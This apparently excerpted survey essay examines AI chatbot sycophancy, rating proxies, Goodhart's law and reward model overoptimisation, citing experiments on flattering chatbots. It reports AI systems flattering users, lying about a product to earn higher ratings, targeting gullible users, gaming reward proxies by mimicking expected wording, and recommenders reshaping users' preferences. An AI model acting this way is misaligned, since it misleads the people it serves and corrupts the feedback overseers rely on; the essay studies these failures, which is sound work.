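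The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study. Someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The figures compare people who got endorsement with people who got criticism.

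| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings or by expected return visits would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

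Which chatbot is worse depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, other people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other side, and some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compare flattery with criticism, but not with having no chatbot to consult.

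### Is a flattering chatbot worse than none?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or how likely an event was. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, and some did not discuss it.

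The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who used it and leaned in opposite directions made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chatbot. If they had taken the arguments at face value, they should have ended up further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions had expected them to. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

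The likely explanation is that slanted advice still contains information. A chatbot that gives someone five reasons in favour and three against may mention a reason they hadn't thought of, and people who know that chatbots flatter can discount the flattery. So people's approval of ordinary chatbots is partly deserved.

Approval also fell when there was too much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' seemingly contradictory result came from a different comparison, between endorsement and criticism of a person's own behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with a more flattering one, and many of their tasks, such as forecasting the stock market, give people little reason to feel judged.

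A third experiment helps explain how both results could be right. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the version with no special instructions on 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version on 8.7%.

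The team then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. Approval may therefore rise with flattery up to about the amount chatbots already provide, and then level off or fall. If so, a company that followed its ratings would have little reason to make its chatbot more flattering, but would get lower ratings if it made the chatbot less flattering.

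The accurate version was probably also colder, since Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both its tone and its readiness to disagree. People may have disliked its tone rather than its accuracy. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, similarly distinguishes emotional support from agreement, and says that models learn to confuse the two when ratings reward affirmation. A chatbot could sympathise with someone about a ruined family dinner without telling them they were right to walk out. If it does both, a thumbs-up doesn't show which one the person appreciated.

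The lower-rated versions also didn't produce better results in every task. When another 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written, the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly. The emails were fairly simple, so frank criticism may have had little to improve.

### Are ratings the source of the flattery?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that models in three small families were already sycophantic before they learned from any preferences, though many researchers have assumed that chatbots flatter because people's ratings reward it. The study used three tests of sycophancy on versions that the developers had published from each stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. In every one, the model had at least 92% of its later sycophancy score before preference training. That training raised the score in only four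 of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The largest increase in agreement with users' opinions after fine-tuning came from a training stage that involves no human ratings. In the model OLMo 3, agreement rose from 82% to 94% during the final stage, which rewards answers a program can check.

These results weaken the claim that ratings create most of the flattery, at least in small open models. Ratings may still contribute, because developers often use existing chatbots to write the examples for fine-tuning, and if those chatbots had learned from ratings, they could have passed the flattery on. Unlike GPT-4o, none of the three families was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users. Preference training also didn't consistently remove the flattery, though one would expect it to if people reliably rated flattering answers lower.

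Companies now rely less on ratings than they once did. Sharma and colleagues write that developers often add training data generated from written principles, though human feedback still plays a central role. It is unclear how much this has changed the chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. But the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time, on questions where a model that ignored those views would agree about 50% of the time.

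Scores that count agreement with users as a fault also have a construct validity problem, because agreeing is correct when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a newer test, SycoDrift, that first records whether each user claim is valid, how much is at stake, and how open the question is. A grader can then count agreement as a fault only when the claim needed correcting.

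### Asking again after the consequences

If the trouble is that people rate advice before they know how it turned out, a company could ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain what this changes. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the prediction depends on what the chatbot has just told them. In simplified form:

Immediate rating ≈ Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

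Rating in hindsight ≈ Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *U*(*s*) is how good the result would be for the person, *b*(*s*) is how likely the person thinks *s* is after the conversation, and *P*(*s*) is how likely *s* is according to a source the conversation hasn't influenced. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing *b*, without improving the result.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one set is 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, buying it looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, worth 0, so the lie gets the better immediate rating. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1, which is less than the honest answer's 0.

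Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and its result. A language model also simulated the shoppers during training. The team then recruited 200 people to each shop with one of the versions. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirements.

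| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (1 is best, −1 is worst) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would think the assistants were equally good. For the version trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of what people got.

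Shopping for a product with one fixed requirement is an easy case. The participants were playing a role, and they learned within minutes whether the television was 8K. The person who quarrelled with their sister may never find out what would have happened if they had stayed at the table. Simulating the consequences avoids the wait but replaces the real result with a model's guess. Liang and colleagues argue that these guesses can be wrong without encouraging deception, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence the guesses. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

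### People can say what they want

So far, this section has treated a person's response as a single number, but people who use chatbots also write sentences. The film viewer in the earlier simulation could type that they like films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, and no engineer would have to add a country field. Someone who asked for the boiling point of ethanol could say that 78 °C was all they needed, and someone who got a wrong answer could explain what was wrong with it. Free text can convey much more than a click or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. In ordinary use it would solve many of the problems in the earlier sections, even if it doesn't answer the argument that some gap must always remain.

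Some evidence suggests that these explanations add information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares two ways for a language model to improve an answer, one using a user's feedback and the other using only the conversation. The conclusion, given in the title, is that feedback provides information the model would not have found by itself. Language models can also help with feedback that people never put into words. Wang and colleagues trained their model, which predicted satisfaction from how people used AI overviews, to focus on the actions that would most distort the prediction if misinterpreted.

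The regretful users in Sharma and colleagues' data returned to the conversation and described what had happened after they sent the message. This shows another advantage of text, since a thumbs-up or click could not have recorded what they described.

A chatbot can ask questions too. Before giving an opinion on the family dinner, it could ask how the sister would describe the evening. This would bring in her point of view, which flattering answers tend to leave out. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies in their study were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

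But telling a chatbot more about yourself also gives it more to agree with. Naveed and Fain had the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini give feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work. When the user added that they really liked the piece, the feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons where there was a difference. Williams and colleagues' chatbot used similar information more harmfully, picking out gullible users from descriptions of their character.

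Users may also judge an answer without ever expressing the judgement, as Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They trained simulated users on records of real conversations to produce private thoughts and a rating at every turn. The simulated users worked as well as a separate language model judge as a source of rewards for training a chatbot, and needed less than half the computing power. The simulated thoughts may be good guesses about what people think, but nobody can check them against thoughts that real users kept to themselves.

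People can only report what they know. Some of the users who had adopted false beliefs after talking to Claude wrote messages such as "you've opened my eyes". Most kept those beliefs, so their written feedback was as favourable as their ratings.

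## What happens when a proxy is pushed harder?

A chatbot company can use predicted ratings to choose between two answers or among 60,000. Even if the predictions are equally accurate in both cases, choosing among 60,000 is much more likely to select an answer whose predicted rating is too high. A small gap between a proxy and satisfaction can therefore become a large one as a system gets better at raising the proxy.

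### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this breakdown can happen.

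Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a film's rating equals how much people like it plus some random error, and a service promotes the highest-rated film out of thousands. The film is probably good, but it probably also got lucky. If liking and error are independent, follow bell curves, and the error averages zero, then

expected liking = average + (rating − average) × Var(liking) / (Var(liking) + Var(error))

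where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. When the two variances are equal, a film rated two points above average is typically only one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because a higher rating still means a better film on average, and a company can simply discount its ratings.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern holds in the ordinary range but not beyond it. Among people who watch up to an hour of video a day, those who watch more may be more satisfied. A system that pushes people towards six hours relies on this pattern holding at a level where nobody has checked it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, warns that this variant is harder to anticipate than the effect of noise because the change can be sudden.

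In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, satisfied people tend to open an app often. If the company sends them more notifications, they may open it more often without being any more satisfied.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the proxy to serve their own goals. A hotel owner who knows that a booking site ranks hotels by guest ratings can buy five-star reviews. The ratings may have been a good guide until owners had a reason to corrupt them.

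### Spending everything on what the proxy counts

A proxy can also leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why this matters more when resources are limited. It describes the state of the world as a list of features, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), such as how entertaining or how varied a feed is. A person's true utility *U*(*s*) and a cost *C*(*s*) both rise with every feature, and only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. Each feature *i* has a lowest possible value, *b*ᵢ. The system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the features.

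Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose variety is missing from the proxy and is still above its minimum. The system could then get a higher score by reducing variety slightly and using the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, so it has not yet reached a final state. This holds however much people value variety.

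Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a recommender with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls as the system optimizes the proxy. Utility also eventually fell with every other pair of features they tried as the proxy.

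The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an even simpler example with two features. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can be negative, and the possible states satisfy

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The proxy is *x* alone. For a video service, *x* might be how entertaining the videos are and *y* how informative.

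The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. The proxy reaches its maximum at about (4.25, 0), which is worth only 4.25. Suppose the service starts at (3, 3) and gives up *y* only when it has to:

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the service has resources to spare, so it can raise *x* without lowering *y*. By the end, raising *x* by 0.08 lowers *y* by a whole unit, though a company that measured only *x* would see progress at every step.

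If the service instead starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4, utility rises to 6 at (4, 2) and then falls to 4.25. People end up slightly better off than they were at the start, even though the service pushed the proxy as far as it could.

### When does maximising a proxy do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem requires that, for every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* be compact. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. If this condition holds and some feature omitted from the proxy can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level.

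Neth argues that this proviso makes the condition too weak to explain actual harm. The example with *x* and *y* satisfies compactness, but the service that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because *y* cannot fall below zero.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* + *y*))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, and maximising *x* from (3, 3) still makes things worse. But compactness fails, because the condition ignores the lower limits on features, and utility never drops below 0 however far *y* falls. A theory of harmful proxies should surely cover cases where utility has a lower bound.

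Neth proposes two replacements. In what follows, *S* is the set of possible states and *s*⁰ is the starting state. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum:

for every *s* in *S* that maximises *U*, there is an omitted feature *k* with *s*ₖ > *b*ₖ

Since maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, it cannot lead to a best state. It might still improve on the present one, which is why Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance:

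for some omitted feature *k*, *s*⁰ₖ > *b*ₖ, and *U*(*s*⁰) > *U*(*s*) for every *s* in *S* with *s*ₖ = *b*ₖ

If a feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and losing all of it would outweigh any improvement elsewhere, then maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

Minimal Balance holds in the example because the best state has plenty of *y*. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), since no state with *y* = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Both conditions depend only on how states compare, so putting a lower bound on utility doesn't change whether they hold.

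Neth also describes an incomplete proxy that does no harm. Suppose true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy is *y*. The best plan is to spend everything on *y*, so maximizing the proxy leads to the best possible state. People care about *x* here, but never enough to justify spending resources on it.

Whether Actual Balance holds for a real service depends on what it already offers. A system that counts only minutes watched can do a lot of harm to a varied, informative feed but may do little to a poor one. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and don't show how quickly harm arrives, so a company might never push its proxy far enough to cause it. Similarly, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that calling a proxy "hackable" doesn't establish whether the strategy a system learns will be harmful, because researchers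 use the term for any proxy that ranks at least one pair of strategies in the wrong order.

A slight error in some proxies can do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward reaching a goal but also give a little credit for steps towards it. Suppose a search engine earns 100 points when someone finds an answer and 5 points whenever they open a promising page. If finding the answer means that the person won't search again for 1,000 time steps, success earns about 0.1 points per time step. An engine that keeps the person opening one promising page per time step earns 5, so it scores highest by never letting them finish.

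### Measuring the decline

Researchers need to know the true outcome as well as the proxy to observe this decline in a trained system, but asking people to judge every answer would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then selected answers that scored well on a small model and checked how the gold model scored them.

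The simplest form of selection is best-of-*n*, in which a chatbot writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises by about

*d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* represents how far selection has moved the answers from what the chatbot usually writes, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For illustration, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25:

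| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means raising a proxy past the point where the outcome it stands for begins to fall. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. When they used reinforcement learning to change the chatbot itself, they found a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores.

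Bell-curve noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average. Something else must have gone wrong at high proxy scores, perhaps an extremal failure. But the gold score is also a proxy, so these experiments show two models coming to disagree and don't directly measure whether people became less satisfied.

The rise and fall is one of four patterns that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) identifies as selection becomes stronger. True quality can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. The paper presents a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once under best-of-*n* and similar methods. As stated, this seems too general. If true quality went up, down and up again as proxy scores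 increased, the average could also change direction more than once. The four patterns cover cases where true quality changes direction at most once as proxy scores increase.

In one experiment, the proxy agreed with true quality except among its top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a less greedy selection method improved true quality by about 10% over best-of-*n* once there were about 50 answers to choose from. A company that checked its reward model on typical answers could easily miss this fault.

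Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a company can push a proxy given the number of comparisons it has collected. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, *K* is the amount of optimisation (the square of Gao and colleagues' *d*), *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, pushing harder can't raise this limit, and it risks overoptimisation. Collecting more comparisons raises it only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm of *M*, which increases its square root by just 41%.

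Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons supported this pattern. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Gao and colleagues' model had. For the smallest proxy, though, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human judges or by training a chatbot on the proxy. If it holds in those settings, a company with twice as many ratings should optimize only slightly harder against its reward model.

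### Which errors stay harmless?

An error in a proxy matters only if it changes what the system chooses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the best of a million does no damage. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a prompt change raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to mimic the expected wording but was no better at identifying defects.

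El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that when errors vary from answer to answer, the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, that is, on how large the rare errors are. Heights have a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, while video views have a heavy tail, since a few videos get thousands of times the average. If errors have a heavy tail and satisfaction does not, nearly all of the very highest scores will be mistakes.

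Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that are related to the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero among items with extremely high scores, but the average value of the goal keeps rising with the score. They call this the benign form. For independent errors with a quarter of the goal's variance, the true advantage of items scoring far above average is about 80% of their apparent advantage.

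In their example of the strong form, large errors are most common for items of low value, as when the worst videos have the most misleading titles. The goal then falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. A thinner tail, which can help in other cases, makes the goal fall faster here because a very high score is then even stronger evidence of low value.

A company can learn from these results what to look for, but they are hard to apply because measuring the error on an item requires knowing its true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Until someone does such a study for clicks or thumbs-up ratings, we can't say which form is typical.

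A proxy's errors can also do harm without causing a decline. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall if a model often writes a poor answer and the proxy gives that answer a mediocre score. The score isn't high enough to make the model settle on the poor answer permanently, but it can keep the model there for a long time. A company might conclude from the slow progress that its chatbot was already close to the best it could do.

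### Changing the person instead of the product

A recommender can also get more clicks by changing what its users want. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For some items, each click raises μ by a small fixed amount and each refusal lowers it by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, 200 more clicks than refusals raise μ from 0 to 2 and the chance of a click from 50% to 88%.

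Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 rounds. The one that always chose the items whose appeal grew fastest got the most clicks in the long run, and it also changed the user's interests fastest. Bandit algorithms that had to learn from clicks changed those interests more slowly, and random recommendations changed them most slowly. A company that sees clicks rise over several months may have learned what its users like or may have changed what they like, and the rise could look much the same either way.

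The model lets interests grow without limit, though real interests presumably don't. It also treats items as unrelated to each other, which, according to *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022), conflicts with how collaborative filtering works. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends the analysis to users whose interests also shift at random. Field evidence, such as Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, suggests that feeds influence people, but modestly.

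A feedback loop can also change behaviour without changing anyone's tastes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated recommenders that learn from choices influenced by their own earlier recommendations. Users came to behave more alike without a matching gain in utility. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a simulation tool and sets out to replicate the study, the simulated users knew only roughly how much they would enjoy each item and paid attention to its position in the list. If a recommender places the same few items near the top for everyone, more people will choose them, and the recommender will then learn that they are popular.

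When a system changes what people want, it is unclear which wants should count. The chatbot that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained sometimes talked users out of a trip it had failed to book. The conversation failed by what those users wanted at the start, but it may have succeeded by what they wanted at the end. A rating given afterwards records only the later view. Such changes aren't always faults, since a good film service also introduces people to films they didn't know they would like. A reasonable test might be whether the person would have welcomed the change if told about it in advance, but clicks don't record that.

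### Updating, combining and stopping

If a proxy is reliable only near the starting point, a company could follow it for a short distance and then replace it. In Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, an interview about the 2021 paper, Hadfield-Menell describes proxies as a source of "local directions of improvement". The paper makes this precise with a quantity called sensitivity, which is how much utility a feature adds for each unit of resources spent on it:

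sensitivity of feature *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

In Neth's example at (4, 2), *y* is four times as sensitive as *x*, so the service should stop raising *x* and start raising *y*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive features guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the system wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast for people to update the proxy. They also show that repeatedly trading off the most and least sensitive features, while keeping everything else fixed, leads to the best state.

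Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how much each contributes to true utility. A company that could do so would have little need for a proxy. If *y* is missing from the records, nobody will know when to switch to it. A more practical version is to retrain a reward model on new human judgements as the chatbot changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but that each round helps less than the one before.

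Averaging several proxies reduces noise well if their errors are independent. When satisfaction and error have equal variance, on average half of an item's apparent advantage on a single measure is real, as with the films above. With the average of ten measures whose errors are independent, the real share rises to ten elevenths. If all ten are calculated from the same clicks and share the same error, it remains half. Ten measures of how entertaining a video is also won't show whether it is informative.

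*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training a system against all proxies that correlate strongly enough with the true reward. This protects against more kinds of error than relying on one proxy. But someone has to decide how strong the correlation is, which requires some evidence about the true reward. A correlation among ordinary answers also may not hold among extreme ones.

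Neth suggests maximising the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. The company only has to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure each feature. In the example that starts at (3, 3), stopping at the first decline would leave utility at 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. The strategy can't guarantee an improvement, since utility may fall from the beginning, but it limits the loss.

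Developers can choose the stopping point in several ways. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm calculates it from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores might come from a slower and more expensive judge. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, and Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping early. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests basing the limit on the number of comparisons. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to watch for a decline, but it relies on the formula being right about human satisfaction.

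A decline in satisfaction is easiest to notice when it happens quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But people may take months to tire of a video service, and by then a new competitor or a change in the news could also explain their dissatisfaction. Neth points out that a company that doesn't know the cause might stop optimising a proxy that was doing good, or continue optimising one whose harm was hidden by improvements elsewhere. Randomly assigning some users to keep the old system would help identify the cause, provided that the company continues the comparison for long enough.

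Stopping is harder still if the system has changed the person. If a service gradually turns someone who liked documentaries into a fan of gambling streams, that person may sincerely say, when asked, that its recommendations have improved. To notice the change, the company would need a record of what the person hoped to get from the service when they joined.

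## Is the gap intrinsic to computational systems?

A film service could keep a record of what each person hoped for when they joined, but that record would leave things out too. Zobel and colleagues argue that this is true of everything a computer stores about people. In their view, the gap between proxies and satisfaction is an intrinsic property of computational systems, so better engineering can repair particular faults but can't close it. They don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes to roughly this:

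1. A computer system can use only the input it receives.
2. That input consists of literal representations of what people do and of the things they choose among.
3. A representation is never as rich as what it represents.
4. People's satisfaction may depend on something that the representation leaves out.
5. Some mismatch between the proxy and satisfaction is therefore inevitable.
6. The system can't discover the mismatch unaided, because it can check its performance only against the same representation.

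The simulation of film viewers shows how much damage a mismatch can do in one design, but it can't establish that every system has a mismatch. The general claim therefore depends on these six steps.

### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument go back to 1985, when two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto wrote about how poorly programs represent the world. One of them, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, began with a false alarm from 5 October 1960. The American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar signals bounced off the rising moon.

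In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether a mathematical proof that the software was correct could have prevented this. It probably couldn't, because such a proof only shows that a program matches its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. If the designers had written both without thinking of the moon, the two could still have matched.

In a simpler example from Smith, someone specifies a program that takes a number and returns two numbers whose product is that number. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, but the person who wrote it wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to rule out 1. Testing the program in a simulation may not help, since the simulation comes from the same model of the world.

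The sixth step of the argument makes a similar point. When the simulated film service counts clicks, it checks its choices against its own model of the viewer, in which a click means liking. A high count doesn't show whether that model is right.

Smith expects such failures because models are "inherently partial". A program that calculates drug doses might use a patient's weight but ignore their taste in music. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often miss bicycles, leaving cyclists waiting. Yet a program's actions affect the whole world, including the parts its model leaves out, so the drug acts on the whole patient and not just on the features used to calculate the dose.

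The other Xerox researcher, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system (Suchman, 1985, *Plans and Situated Actions*). The system's designers had assumed that people act on plans already in their heads, so that a machine could help them by recognising the plan. Suchman argues that plans are necessarily vague and that people work out what to do from the circumstances they meet. Any piece of behaviour is open to "indefinitely many ascriptions of meaning or intent", and people can express one intention through many actions.

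Suchman begins by comparing two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards the destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course. Similarly, someone looking for a film may recognise a good choice when they see it but give poor answers to a form that asks for their preferences in advance.

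In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish questions whether designers can close the gap by recording more about the situation. They usually assume that context is a kind of information, that they can decide in advance which parts of it matter, that the same parts matter every time, and that context is separate from the activity itself. A country column in a film catalogue fits these assumptions well. Dourish argues instead that people settle what is relevant as they go along. Two people discussing a book may ignore where they are until one says the place is too public, and then their location becomes the subject.

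Similarly, a viewer who has never cared about a film's length may care tonight because a guest has to catch the last bus. If Dourish is right, the columns that matter in a catalogue change from one evening to the next.

Organisations can also approach the problem from the other side, by changing what people do until it fits the records. Agre, in *Surveillance and capture*, describes how designers systematically reorganise activities so that computers can track them in real time. Later, Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divided this process into five stages, with a library as one of the examples:

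| Stage | What happens in a library |
|---|---|
| Analysis | An analyst reduces lending to books, patrons and actions such as checking out and returning |
| Articulation | The analyst works out which sequences of actions the rules allow |
| Imposition | The library makes people follow those sequences, for instance with a theft detector and a guard at the door |
| Instrumentation | Staff put bar codes on the books and scan them at every loan |
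| Elaboration | The library uses the accumulated records for other purposes, such as evaluating performance |

The record of a loan leaves out very little that the library needs for lending, because the library has largely defined a loan as what its scanner records. Similarly, the record of someone pressing a like button can be complete because the software defines what counts as a press, but no company can define whether the person liked the post.

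### When an incomplete record is good enough

In *Situated Action*, Clancey argues that critics such as Suchman need not deny that computers can model human action, as Vera and Simon had taken them to do. Clancey claims only that a model is "merely an abstraction", which can describe and generate patterns of behaviour without being an equivalent mechanism. But a measure of satisfaction only has to be accurate enough for the decision it informs, so it doesn't need to be an equivalent mechanism.

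This weakens the move from the third step to the fifth. Suppose *w* stands for everything about a situation and φ(*w*) for the record a computer keeps of it. The record is incomplete if two different situations produce the same φ, which is true of practically any record. It is inadequate for a decision only if the two situations also call for different choices:

φ(*w*) = φ(*w*′), but the best choice in *w* differs from the best choice in *w*′

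Whether a record is adequate depends on its purpose. A thermostat records only the temperature, which is enough to keep a room at 19 °C but may not be enough to keep people comfortable, since someone with a fever might want the room warmer at the same reading.

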